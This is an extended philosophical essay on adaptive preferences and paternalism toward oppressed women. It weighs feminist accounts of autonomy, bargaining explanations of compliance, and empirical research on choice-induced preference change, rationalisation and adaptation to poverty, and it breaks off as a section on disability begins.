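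In her argument about paternalism, Khader says that if good social conditions are part of autonomy, then privileged people are by definition more autonomous than oppressed people, and so have a stronger claim to run their own lives. She adds that dominant groups have long justified their power this way. She also thinks the definition would encourage people to treat what the oppressed say about themselves with extra suspicion.

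The definition also removes the best-known objection to coercion, that it violates the coerced person's autonomy, and even allows coercion to increase her autonomy by forcing her into better conditions. Khader shows that some people do reason this way. Oshana herself says that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary to preserve a person's autonomy, and a 2018 collection's editors report that some people infer from relational theories that they need not respect women's "bad" choices.

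Lastly, the definition hides the losses that interventions cause. If opportunities and self-government are parts of a single good, more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy straightening her hair, and someone removes the chance to do it in order to widen women's options. Khader accepts that this may be worth doing. But Lydia has lost something she cares about, and an account on which she has simply gained autonomy gives us no reason to notice that loss. What oppressed people care about also often indicates what contributes to their wellbeing, in ways that outsiders find hard to see.

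### Degrees, dimensions and the last word

Stoljar defended these accounts in 2014 by arguing that autonomy requires only the "freedom to do otherwise" than follow oppressive norms, so her account supports giving women options but not forcing them to use them. Khader answers that this restriction is ad hoc, because if an autonomous life matters for how the person lives it, it is strange for the mere opportunity to be enough. She adds that force is sometimes the best way to create an opportunity, as with compulsory vaccination. Clare Chambers has argued on similar grounds for a ban on breast implants, because women cannot easily escape the expectation of large breasts while other women have the operation.

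Her charge that the restriction is ad hoc seems too quick. Nussbaum restricts governments in the same way and can give reasons for doing so, such as the value of choosing. The point about collective action is stronger, but a ban like Chambers's would not be purely paternalistic. If most women would rather be free of the expectation, but each would lose too much by defying it alone, the ban helps them get what they want. It is still paternalistic towards a woman who wants the implants for her own reasons.

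Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination concerns the opportunities a person's society gives her, self-governance concerns her skills of reflection and decision, and self-authorization concerns whether she regards herself as entitled to decide. A woman can lack the opportunities and have the other two in full, so saying that oppression has reduced her autonomy does not call her competence into question. Khader replies that Mackenzie still has to explain why self-governance should outweigh opportunity when they conflict. If self-governance always outweighs opportunity, Khader suspects that it is the true core of autonomy, and thinks it would be simpler to call the other dimensions opportunities.

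Khader also imagines a girl whom sexism had excluded from an advanced maths class, but who takes it only because she went to the wrong room. Khader thinks that accounts like Mackenzie's would have to call this an exercise of the girl's autonomy. Mackenzie could reply that the girl gained an opportunity without using her self-governance to get it, and that the three dimensions of autonomy are meant to distinguish having opportunities from governing oneself.

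Another response is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Friedman considers a woman who stays with an abusive partner because of religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Friedman thinks coercion makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the woman's choice reflects what she cares about. If the choice does reflect her deepest commitments, it passes a threshold and is autonomous, though less so than the choice of a woman who rejects subservient norms altogether. Someone who adopts such a threshold can say that oppression reduces a woman's autonomy and still leave her in charge of her own life. Who counts as autonomous then depends on where the threshold is. If it is as low as in Sarah Buss's account, on which only afflictions such as severe pain, depression or obsession undermine self-government, nearly every oppressed adult will pass.

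Enoch has a more direct answer, because he distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. Nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last word. The woman who goes hungry falls short of nonalienation, so her choice does not add to the value of her life as an autonomous choice would. But refusing to let her make it would violate her sovereignty. Enoch thinks that the deficit weakens the reasons against interference, so he does not fully accept Khader's position. He is cautious about political conclusions, though, partly because of sovereignty. He also denies that the diagnosis insults the woman, since the fault lies in her situation.

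Khader could fairly reply that officials will not keep these values apart, and will take "not autonomous" as permission to decide for people. Enoch anticipates a similar objection and answers that if announcing a true conclusion would have terrible effects, that is a reason not to announce it, but no reason to disbelieve it. Khader holds that we may choose between competing reasonable definitions partly by their effects. This seems right for a technical term like autonomy, but the harm she fears comes mainly from the assumption that people who fall short of autonomy lose their claim to decide, and one can reject that assumption under any definition.

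Her own reasons for distrusting paternalism make this easier. She argues that outsiders often misunderstand what people will lose from a change meant to help them, that interference can reinforce the belief that oppressed people are poor judges of their interests, and that reformers lose valuable information when they ignore objections. These points would hold even if the women's preferences were not fully their own. As for premise 2, even if the deferential wife's ranking came from her upbringing, replacing it with an outsider's would not give her one that was any more her own.

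The table applies four of the tests to three cases, with Lydia as Khader first describes her, complying for the sake of her career.

| Case | Frankfurt: does she endorse it? | Christman: would she disown it if she saw how it arose? | Stoljar (2000): does it depend on an oppressive norm that she accepts? | Oshana: does she control her own life? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deferential wife's wish to defer | Yes, so it is her own | Probably not, so it is her own | Yes, so it is not her own | No, because her husband decides |
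| The other housewife's wish not to mind washing the dishes | Yes, so it is her own and her dislike is not | Only if the memory of learning it turns her against it | Yes, so it is not her own | Yes, if she could safely refuse to do them |
| Lydia's decision to straighten her hair | Yes, so it is her own | No, because she knows exactly why she does it | No, so it is her own | Not fully, if refusing would damage her career |

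## Bargains mistaken for beliefs

Lydia, the attorney who straightens her hair so that clients will see her as competent, may well wish they saw her that way even if she didn't straighten it. If so, she is making a constrained choice, which means she accepts the best available option while preferring one that is unavailable. Constraint has shaped what she does but not how she ranks her options, so premise 1 of the outsider's argument, that constraint shaped the preference, is false in her case. She has no adapted preference, so we cannot ask whether such a preference is a good guide to her interests.

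### What a choice from a short list reveals

Suppose three women can either carry bricks at a kiln or stay at home without wages. They might also have liked to work in a sewing workshop, but their district doesn't have one. Their hypothetical rankings are as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Workshop | Kiln | Home |
| Meena | Kiln | Workshop | Home |
| Latha | Kiln | Home | Workshop |

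All three work at the kiln. An official who sees them there learns that each prefers the kiln to staying at home, but not where any of them ranks the workshop. The official would learn even less if more options were unavailable. If a shop job and a plot of land were also out of reach, there would be five options and 120 possible rankings, of which 60 put the kiln above home but only 24 put it first.

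If a workshop opens nearby, Asha will leave the kiln, but the official still won't be able to tell Meena's case from Latha's. Only Latha's ranking looks like sour grapes, but she may dislike sewing because she used to do it for a living.

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that the women in Nussbaum's examples are like Asha. Baber thinks Jayamma, the brick carrier, would rank a better job first, her present job without outrage second, and her present job with outrage last. Since Jayamma cannot get a better job, she does as well as she can by staying calm. Vasanti would rank a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and destitution without beatings last. She thought a home without beatings was impossible until her family, contrary to custom, took her back.

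Baber thinks that critics of utilitarianism go wrong by treating preferences as cravings. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information, so a person can prefer something without longing for it. As a dieter, she has stopped craving cheese, but she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight. Jayamma may not yearn for equal pay, but if she would take it, she prefers it. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences therefore already has a reason to want her to have it. The same may be true of Elster's fox. If he would jump for the grapes as soon as someone took down the fence, his ranking never changed, and the planner who kept the fence misjudged his preferences.

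This is a good answer for the women Nussbaum describes, but it depends partly on the definition. If a preference is whatever a person would choose once informed, then any change of mind after new information counts as revealing what they wanted all along. Baber says the villagers in Andhra Pradesh learned that better conditions were feasible, and she doubts they would ever have said they liked dirty water. She is probably right, but this is an easy case because hardly anyone likes dirty water. A woman who turns down a literacy class is a harder case, because she may begin to want to read only after months of lessons.

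Baber accepts that preferences sometimes adapt. Her example is the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, in which several hostages became attached to their captors and defended them after being freed. One begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Unlike Vasanti, the hostages were not eager to take the chance to escape. Yet even here an outsider could be mistaken about a hostage's motives, since she might think she would be safer in a getaway car than in a vault the police were about to storm.

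### What a woman wants and what she thinks she is owed

Nussbaum observes that Vasanti had not thought of the abuse as a violation of her rights. This concerns Vasanti's beliefs, not how she ranked her preferences. Baber calls such claims speculative because Nussbaum does not report discussing rights or personhood with the women. But Nussbaum and Baber could both be right, since a person may want something without believing anyone owes it to her.

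Surveys about wife-beating show how easy it is to confuse reporting a rule with believing in it. In 19 countries, according to figures Baber cites, at least a third of women agreed that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. She suggests that many were reporting the local rules, because someone who has known no other rules may not distinguish what her community permits from what is right. In Nigeria the proportion fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and elsewhere women with more education were less likely to agree. She takes this as evidence that the women had lacked information about other ways of living. However, the figures would look the same if the women had sincerely believed in the rule and education had changed their minds.

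Even a woman who sincerely thinks a beating is justified probably prefers not to be beaten, just as a motorist may think a parking fine is fair and still prefer not to pay it. The surveys therefore give little reason to think that constraint has changed what women want. A woman's beliefs about what she is owed still matter, because she is less likely to look for a way out if she thinks she deserves her treatment.

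### Prisoners and dupes

Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two stereotypes of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows the rules entirely against her will and would throw off her veil if nobody forced her to wear it. The "dupe of patriarchy" believes in the rules completely. An outsider who holds either stereotype assumes that the women all think the same way, either exactly as she would (the prisoner) or nothing like her (the dupe).

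Narayan contrasts the stereotypes with what women of the Pirzada community in India say about wearing the burqa. Many complain that it makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and some joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education, and call themselves "frogs in a well". They are clearly not dupes, but many also think of the burqa as part of who they are and would feel uncomfortable without it. Others point out that it lets them go out without changing their clothes, or slip off to the cinema when their husbands think they are at the bazaar.

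Narayan describes such women as choosing a bundle of things they want and things they don't, because they lack the power to separate them. Suppose that wearing the burqa comes with the respect of one's family. One woman would prefer to have the respect without the burqa, while another would wear it even if her family didn't care. Both will wear it as long as going without it means losing that respect. There is no simple answer to whether the first woman wants to wear it, because what she wants is the respect that comes with it.

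She also suggests that people may see their situation more clearly when oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. She knew women in India who gave in to strong pressure to accept an arranged marriage, and she judged that they knew quite well what they were agreeing to and why. If she is right, an outsider should not assume that the preferences of the most constrained people have adapted the most.

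Narayan wants the state to protect women from coercion and to widen their options, but not to ban practices like veiling. She asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up and manhandling them while they scrub it off. She thinks a choice deserves protection from state interference if a normal adult made it without literal coercion, even under heavy social pressure. Both women in the burqa example would keep that protection, so the state would not have to find out which was which.

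### Protection in exchange for obedience

Kandiyoti's *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988) gives a wider explanation of why women comply. She uses "patriarchal bargain" to mean a set of rules about relations between men and women that both sides go along with but may also contest. Women usually have the weaker position, and their strategies depend on what the rules offer them.

In what Deniz Kandiyoti calls classic patriarchy, found in North Africa, the Middle East, and South and East Asia, a girl marries young into a household headed by her husband's father, where she has to obey the men and her mother-in-law. In return she can expect protection and, if she has sons, eventual authority over their wives. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, wives could expect less support from their husbands, and they guarded their independence. When a rice project in the Gambia gave irrigated land and credit only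 to men, their wives would not work on it for nothing, and the men had to pay them or lend them a plot. Kandiyoti admits that these are simplified types, but the contrast suggests that submission often depends on what a woman gets for it.

The idea of a bargain also helps explain why some women defend rules that restrict them. When poverty or new kinds of work break up the extended household, a woman who spent her youth obeying her mother-in-law may find that her own sons move out and choose their own wives. She has kept her side of the bargain but will not get the benefits. Kandiyoti suggests that some women respond by insisting on the old rules, including veiling, to hold men to their obligations. An outsider could easily mistake this for a sincere belief that women should obey.

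But bargains and beliefs can coexist. Kandiyoti says that the prospect of inheriting older women's authority encourages women to internalise the system thoroughly, and that bargains also shape the less conscious parts of how women see themselves. A woman might accept the system as a bargain at 18 and believe in it by 50, without noticing when her mind changed.

### Silence and hidden savings

The economist Bina Agarwal thinks that Sen overstated women's acceptance of inequality, and that women who do not protest may still reject it. One of her examples is Nhanu, a Tamang woman from Nepal, who had bought a bronze drinking bowl with the profits of her trading trips. When her brothers divided the family property, they gave the bowl to one of the brothers. Nhanu watched in silence, though she knew the bowl was hers. She got it back only because another brother spoke up for her.

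Other women resist in secret. Women in Bangladesh told researchers about one wife who stored rice in another woman's house and one whose neighbour was raising a goat for her, so that their husbands would not know. Some women in Sri Lanka who worked with coconut fibre hid their money in several places. After a beating, a woman could reveal one hiding place and let her husband think he had all the money.

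Agarwal also questions whether women who put their families first, like the wife in Sen's bargaining model, are selfless. She points out that a woman who may one day depend on her sons or brothers has selfish reasons to keep their goodwill. Women in South Asia have often given up their share of inherited land to their brothers, but more daughters in Bangladesh now claim theirs, as families have become less reliable sources of support. Agarwal also sees a sign of self-interest in the fact that mothers in northern South Asia invest more in sons than in daughters, since pure altruism probably wouldn't be so selective.

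Her evidence shows more clearly that women want money of their own than that they reject their husbands' authority altogether. She accepts that some women believe parts of the ideology, such as the idea that childcare is women's work. *Rose-Tinted Patriarchy* argues more broadly that scholars reacting against colonial stereotypes of passive women have emphasised women's agency and hidden power so much that they obscure what patriarchy is like. This warning against underestimating women's oppression is fair, since the Sri Lankan women were outwitting husbands who still beat them, but it does not show that the women approved of their oppression.

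### Women who have money and still defer

Some women who receive microcredit, which provides small loans to poor people, mostly women, go on deferring to men. If women deferred to their husbands only because they had no alternative, one might expect them to stop when they had money of their own. Charities often rely on a similar assumption. Khader (2018), in *Some Thoughts About Women's Empowerment*, asks why so many people find it obvious that an independent income leads to women's empowerment, or is empowerment, and mentions advertisements that ask donors to buy a poor woman a goat. Microcredit has attracted similar hopes.

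In *Empowerment Through Self-Subordination?* (2014), Khader discusses microcredit and describes a "self-subordination social recognition paradox", in which a woman can become better off and gain standing in her community by complying with the norms that subordinate her. Ingram's *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) compares three explanations for why some women keep the loan and pretend to be subordinate.

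On Nussbaum's account, the women's preferences have adapted. On Baber's account, they are choosing rationally under constraint, because a loan does not replace the respect and security that come with being seen as a good wife. Ingram finds neither account satisfactory and argues that the women have a divided consciousness, because the microcredit scheme and their community give them recognition for conflicting ways of life. He thinks that living by deceit blurs the distinction between choosing rationally and rationalising, and that women who live this way cannot emancipate themselves.

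Ingram's account fits a woman who no longer knows whether she is pretending. But a person can also knowingly keep up a pretence for years, as the women who hid their money in several places seem to have done. Baber's explanation is simpler in their case. It predicts that they will stop deferring once they can get respect and security without it, whereas they would keep deferring if their preferences had adapted.

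Some evidence for Baber's prediction comes from women in BRAC, a Bangladeshi organisation that runs credit and income schemes through village groups. In the early 1980s, they reported that their husbands had become less abusive and more willing to let them move about, and some openly questioned purdah, the rules that seclude women. One complained that village leaders relaxed the rules for rich men's wives and enforced them against everyone else. These women had joined and stayed, so they may have been more independent than others to begin with. They gained the support of a group as well as an income, which may explain why they did more than women who only had a loan.

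Earning money can also make deference more necessary. The review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses a woman whose husband becomes more violent because she earns more. If she hands over her wages and speaks softly, she may be trying to avoid a beating. The reviewer proposes raising women's incomes and reducing domestic violence together, which would also make it easier to find out what the woman wanted.

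### Telling a bargain from an adapted preference

An aid worker can start by asking about options that are not on offer, to separate a practice from the social approval that comes with it. As well as asking a woman whether she wants to wear the burqa, the aid worker should ask whether she would still wear it if her family and neighbours thought equally well of her either way. A woman who says she would stop is probably making a bargain, wearing the burqa in exchange for their approval.

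This does not work for options that the person cannot imagine. Baber gives the example of a student who chooses Spanish but would have chosen Sanskrit if she had heard of it. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the word "doxa" for what a society takes so much for granted that nobody discusses it. If a woman has never heard of a husband who cooks, she may laugh at the question instead of answering it. The aid worker can describe such a household to her, but if she then says she would like one, it is hard to know whether she has discovered an old preference or formed a new one.

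A more convincing test is to watch what a woman does when she gets a real option, as Baber does with Vasanti. If she takes it quickly and without pressure, she had probably not adapted her preferences to her old situation. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because she may doubt that the offer will last. Baber suggests that American workers who demand coal-mining jobs may not prefer them to green-energy jobs, but may doubt that the green jobs will ever come. Accepting may also bring harm that outsiders don't see, such as a beating or the loss of her reputation. An older woman in Kandiyoti's classic patriarchy may refuse because she has already endured the hardships of the old arrangement and is about to benefit from it. The aid worker should therefore keep the offer open and ask those who refuse what they would risk or lose by accepting.

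She can also compare what people say in public with what they say in private, which is how researchers found out about the rice and the goat. Suppose that 80 of 100 women approve of seclusion at a village meeting, but only 30 do when a woman they trust asks them alone. About 50 were going along with the others. The remaining 30 may have adapted, have good reasons for liking seclusion, or still be afraid. A woman may worry that her husband will hear about the interview or that she will lose a loan if she gives the wrong answer. Others may exaggerate their complaints because they think the interviewer wants to hear them.

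Survey researchers can reduce the fear by asking each woman only how many statements she agrees with. They read one group four harmless statements and a second group the same four plus "A husband may beat his wife". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of the second group agree with the extra statement. Because no woman reveals her own answer to it, an aid worker cannot use the method to learn what a particular woman thinks.

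These checks are better at ruling out adaptation than at establishing it. If a woman says privately that she would rather not defer, and stops when it is safe to do so, she was bargaining. If she says that she likes to defer, and keeps deferring when it is safe to stop, she may have adapted or she may have liked it all along, and only her history could show which.

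## How much people adapt: experiments, panel data and surveys of the poor

An aid worker seldom knows enough of a woman's history to tell whether constraint changed what she wants. Researchers have an advantage because they can question thousands of people, follow them for years, or change participants' expectations in an experiment. But their studies measure three different things, and writers often call all of them adaptation. A woman who works at a kiln that pays women badly may stop feeling unhappy about her wage, come to rank the kiln above better-paid work, or come to believe that women deserve no more. Each change can happen without the others. She could be cheerful about her wage and still leave tomorrow for a higher one, as Baber thinks Jayamma would. Only a change in her ranking would give her an adaptive preference in the strict sense.

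### Liking what one has chosen

Elster compared adaptation to the reduction of cognitive dissonance. The psychologist Jack Brehm published the best-known experiment on that subject in 1956. Participants who chose between two items they valued about equally then rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower (summarised in Sharot 2010). Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. They have commonly explained it as dissonance reduction, since a person who has given up something nearly as good will feel better if she thinks it was worse (Lee and Holyoak 2023). Dozens of experiments repeated the result in the 50 years after Brehm's paper.

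Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the usual design can produce this result among people whose preferences never change. In a typical version, a participant ranks 15 items, chooses between the ones she ranked 7th and 9th, and ranks all 15 again. The researchers add the places the chosen item has climbed to the places the rejected item has fallen. But a quick ranking is an imprecise record of what someone likes, and her choice is a second clue to what she liked all along. About a quarter of participants choose the item they had ranked lower.

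Suppose, for example, that 100 people each hurriedly rank a Monet print 7th and a Van Gogh 9th. On reflection, 75 of them would put the Monet 6th and the Van Gogh 10th, and the other 25 would put the Van Gogh 6th and the Monet 10th. Everyone then chooses the print they really like better and ranks the prints again, this time carefully. For the 75, the Monet climbs one place and the Van Gogh falls one, a spread of 2. For the 25, the Van Gogh climbs three places and the Monet falls three, a spread of 6. The average spread is 3, although nobody has changed their mind.

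Brehm's control group rated the items twice without choosing between them, but this does not solve the problem. Researchers who make this comparison drop the participants who chose their lower-ranked item, but they cannot drop the matching members of the control group because they cannot tell who would have done the same. In the example, they would drop the 25 and find that the Monet had moved ahead by 2 places among the remaining 75. A control group with identical tastes would still include its own 25 lovers of Van Gogh, so its average change would be zero (75 × 2 − 25 × 6 = 0). The researchers would then attribute the difference to choosing.

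Chen and Risen tested the argument on 80 students at the University of Chicago, who ranked 15 postcard-sized art prints. Half of them chose between their 7th and 9th prints before ranking all the prints again, and the other half chose after the second ranking. The two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among those who chose first, and by 1.75 places among those who chose last, who did not yet know they would have to choose. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 40 students in each group, the experiment could not rule out a real effect. The results were consistent with choosing having added nearly two places to the gap between the prints or subtracted nearly one.

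Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the usual design must show spreading whenever people's preferences are stable and their rankings and choices reflect those preferences imperfectly. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed that the proof fails in general, using a model that meets its assumptions but can produce negative spreading. For example, if someone rates one print far above another partly by chance, the gap will probably shrink the next time she rates them, even if she chooses the one she rated higher. The result holds when the two initial ratings are equal. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agreed that researchers should abandon the design, since a sound one would show no change, on average, among people with fixed preferences. But they thought half a century of consistently positive results probably reflected something real.

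Better experiments leave to chance which item a person chooses, or thinks she has chosen. Sharot and colleagues led participants to believe they had chosen between holiday destinations when the outcome had been fixed in advance, and still found spreading. Johansson (2013) secretly swapped what people had picked and also found that choices can affect later preferences. Another team avoided deception by pairing the item they wanted people to choose with something unattractive, and again preferences changed.

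Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had corrected the flaw, with 2,191 participants. They estimated an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no evidence that unpublished failures explained it. An earlier average from this literature was 0.26. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. Both averages are compatible with Chen and Risen's experiment, in which an effect of 0.40 would have been a little over one place in the ranking.

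Some redesigned experiments have found that choosing does not change preferences, including one reported in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* in which participants had to compare the items directly. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) committed to their analysis in advance and paid people according to their choices between lotteries. One lottery offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first saw such lotteries beside plainly worse ones and so chose them, while others saw them beside plainly better ones and so rejected them. Everyone then chose between the original lotteries and new ones, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. Among the 586 participants in the main analysis, those who had earlier chosen the original lotteries chose them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had earlier rejected them chose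 them 6.02 times.

This is good evidence that merely picking something does not make people want it more, at least when money is at stake. It does not count against dissonance reduction, because nobody has anything to regret after turning down a plainly worse lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they did not test choices that involve a trade-off, and that researchers have yet to find a way to study such choices with economically realistic stakes.

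Most of the evidence therefore favours a modest effect of choosing on liking. This effect is less like the cases that worry Sen and Nussbaum than the comparison with sour grapes suggests. The students could have had either print, whereas the fox could not reach the grapes and Jayamma was never offered promotion. Playing down an option one rejected may well involve the same mental process as playing down one that was never available, but the free-choice experiments do not test this.

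### When an outcome looks inevitable

Elster's fox cannot control whether he gets the grapes, so studies of outcomes beyond people's control come closer to his case. People who expect a candidate to win tend to like him more, with a correlation of 0.51 in one study of the 1980 American presidential election. But people may expect a victory because they hope for it, so the correlation alone does not show that expectations shape what they want.

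Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, separated the two by changing what people expected. In the week before the 2000 presidential election, they approached 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California. Each person read one of five versions of a forecast, supposedly from an expert group with an excellent record. The predictions ranged from a win for Al Gore, by 51% to 43%, to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. Participants then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's victory would be.

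Republicans rated a Bush presidency more highly the more likely it seemed, and did the same for a Gore presidency. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell, but rated Bush only slightly higher as his rose, and that trend did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no trend. Kay and colleagues inferred that people rationalise only the outcomes that matter to them.

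Since the forecasts also told people what other voters wanted, Kay and colleagues ran a second experiment without that information. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20%, 50% or 80%. The change was either an increase or a cut, and either very large or small. Students rated a large cut as less desirable when it was less likely, and a large increase as less undesirable when it was more likely. The likelihood of a small change did not affect how students rated it.

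The results are evidence that people shift their evaluations towards what they expect, but the shift was limited, since students still rated cuts far above increases. These students would have done nothing suspicious by Elster's condition, which forbids a person's ranking of two options to reverse merely because the set of available options has changed. Learning may also explain part of the effect. A student who hears that a large increase is 80% likely may infer that the university badly needs the money, and so think better of the increase.

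*Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies of real changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new smoking restrictions in Ontario, and the presidency of Donald Trump. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. They can hardly have learned much about water bottles in that time, so learning is a less likely explanation here.

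Restrictions can also have the opposite effect. Kay and colleagues note that theories of scarcity and of reactance, which is resistance to losing a freedom, predict that people will want something more when it is harder to get. Elster would call these counter-adaptive preferences. If some people respond one way and some the other, a study of averages will show only which response is stronger. A ban on bottled water is also very different from a lifetime of hard work and poor food, so researchers need to follow people for years to find out whether they get used to hardship.

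### Years in poverty

Panel surveys ask the same people the same questions at regular intervals. If people adapted to poverty, their reported life satisfaction would fall when they became poor and then climb back towards its earlier level. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, looked for this pattern among almost 54,000 people who lived in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further the deeper their poverty, but there was little evidence that it recovered while they stayed poor. Clark and colleagues found no cause of becoming poor that explained the lack of adaptation.

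Burchardt used the British Household Panel Survey to study how satisfied people were with their income. Over a single year, people whose income rose or fell were less satisfied than those whose income stayed the same. Over longer periods, people whose income had risen were no more satisfied than those whose income had stayed the same, while those whose income had fallen remained less satisfied. She concluded that people adapt to rising incomes but much less to falling ones.

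Both studies count against the idea that people get used to being poor. They count less against Sen's argument, which was mainly about people with no prospect of a better life and often no experience of one. Someone in Germany who becomes poor usually knows what she has lost and lives among people who still have it. Someone born into poverty has no level of satisfaction from before she was poor, so a researcher can only compare her with other people. Biswas-Diener's pavement dwellers in Calcutta scored near the neutral point, but his interviews cannot show whether they would have scored higher as children or if they had a house.

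Satisfaction is also a poor guide to how people rank their options. A poor man in Germany who remains dissatisfied after five years probably still wants more money, but he may have stopped wanting other things, such as a family or a university degree, without becoming any happier.

### What poor people call essential

Surveys of necessities measure what people think everyone should have. Peter Townsend argued that people are poor if they lack the resources for the diet, activities and living conditions that are customary in their society. Mack and Lansley developed this into the "consensual" method of measuring poverty. Researchers show members of the public a list of items and activities and ask which ones nobody should have to go without. If at least half the respondents call an item necessary, it goes into an index, and people who lack it because they cannot afford it score a point for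 deprivation. Adaptation could undermine the method, because if poor people had lowered their expectations, they would call fewer things necessary and the index would miss some of what they lacked.

Nandy and Pomati (2014), in *Applying the Consensual Method of Estimating Poverty in a Low Income African Setting*, checked for adaptive preferences in Benin, where about a third of the population had incomes below the national poverty line. In 2006, interviewers asked one adult in each of 17,511 households whether each of 26 items was essential for a decent standard of living, "quite necessary" or not needed. A majority called 22 of them essential. The share was 84% for access to drinking water, 77% for electricity, 74% for three meals a day and 59% for being able to buy a television. For 16 of the 22, the interviewers also asked how well the household's needs were met. Nearly half the respondents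 said their need for electricity was not satisfied at all.

Nandy and Pomati classed a household as poor if at least four of these 16 needs were completely unmet, which was true of 31% of households. They compared poor respondents with those who reported no completely unmet needs, allowing for age, sex, household wealth and whether people lived in a town or the countryside. Poor respondents were slightly *more* likely to call each of the 16 items essential. The result was the same in 254 of 256 tests comparing people who lacked a particular item with people who had it. The differences were small, at about 10%, so if 60 in 100 people who were not deprived called an item essential, about 66 in 100 deprived people would.

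Nandy and Pomati call this strong evidence that the people they surveyed had not adapted. But they identified poor people by those people's own reports of unmet needs, and adaptation would change those reports. A woman who eats once a day and has come to think that this is enough may say that her need for food is satisfied, and the analysis would then count her as not deprived of food. If she also says that three meals a day are not essential, she lowers the average for the group that is supposed to be better off. The survey could then show poor people naming more necessities than others, even though some of the poorest had adapted.

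It is hard to say how many such women there were. Households with fewer possessions broadly reported more unmet needs, with 51% of the poorest fifth having at least four, compared with 7% of the richest fifth. But 24% of the poorest fifth reported no need that was wholly unmet. Some of them may have adapted, and others may have had enough food and clean water despite owning little. Nandy and Pomati also found that people with different levels of education largely agreed about what was essential. This is better evidence against widespread adaptation than the reports of unmet needs, because it does not depend on how satisfied people said they were.

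Nandy and Pomati also review studies from four other countries. In Britain, Gordon and Pantazis found no major differences between people with many deprivations and people with few. People who said they were poor all the time were more likely than those who had never been poor to count carpets, a television and a fortnightly night out as necessities. In Switzerland, Crettaz and Suter found that people on low incomes had lowered their expectations on some measures. The effect varied a good deal between measures and barely changed the overall indexes of deprivation.

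In South Africa, people who said they had enough income to make ends meet were more likely than others to call certain items essential, such as eating meat, fish or a vegetarian equivalent every day. Wright and Noble found that people who owned an item were also more likely to call it a necessity. Those who went without could have adapted, but it could also be that people buy what they think they need or come to depend on what they own. When people lacked something, it was usually because they could not afford it, not because they did not want it.

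The most direct evidence of changed wants comes from Sweden, where Halleröd examined whether people said they could not afford an item or did not want it. He found that people with low incomes seemed content with less, though he admitted this evidence was weak. The evidence was stronger that the longer people had been in economic difficulty, the more often they said they did not want things, although they also said more often that they could not afford them. Halleröd took this to mean that people lower their aspirations to escape the discomfort of being worse off than others. Some may instead have been too proud to tell an interviewer they could not pay.

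If Halleröd is right, adjusting one's wants may not bring much relief, because the Germans in the panel study were about as dissatisfied after several years of poverty as they were at the start. The two studies covered different countries and asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does not fit well with Elster's view that people adapt to avoid frustration. Perhaps people in long-term poverty stop wanting holidays and new furniture but still worry about the rent.

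### From averages to one woman

Each kind of study can establish something about groups of people.

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Free-choice experiments that fix the chosen item at random | Whether choosing something makes people like it more, on average | Whether people also think less of things they could never have chosen |
| Studies of expected or newly imposed outcomes | Whether people think better of an outcome once it seems likely or has happened | Whether the new opinion lasts, and whether any individual's ranking has reversed |
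| Panel surveys | Whether people's satisfaction recovers while hardship lasts | What they want, and how people feel who have known nothing else |
| Surveys of necessities | Whether poor and better-off people agree about a decent standard of living | Whether those who have adapted most say that they lack anything |

An aid worker cannot use any of these results to decide whether a particular woman's preference is adaptive, partly because the effects are averages, and modest ones. If choosing has an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, about 66 of every 100 people who choose will show more spreading than the median person who does not, but so will 50 of every 100 people who do not choose. So if a person's ratings shift after a choice, they might have shifted without it.

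Calling a preference adaptive is also a claim about what caused it. To test that claim for one woman, a researcher would need to know what she would have wanted if she had had other options. In an experiment, a control group can stand in for this missing comparison because the researcher needs only an average. But nobody has lived the same woman's life with different options, and even a sister who went to school differs from her in other ways.

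Even a complete record of her rankings would not settle the question. In Chen and Risen's experiment, 23% of the students reversed the order of their 7th and 9th prints between the first ranking and the second. Reversals were just as common among students who had not yet had to choose between the two prints, and for whom nothing relevant had changed in the few minutes between the rankings. If one of the prints had become unavailable during that time, all of the students who reversed their order would have counted as having adapted under Elster's condition against such reversals. To tell whether a woman's ranking reversed because she lost an option, an outsider would first need to know how often it reverses when she has lost nothing.

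## Disability: when outsiders judge a good life to be a bad one

Premise 3 of the outsider's argument requires him to know both what is good for a person and which of her preferences have adapted. Disability gives researchers an unusual chance to check whether outsiders know what is good for a person. They can ask healthy people how they would fare with a particular impairment, and then ask people who have it how they are faring.

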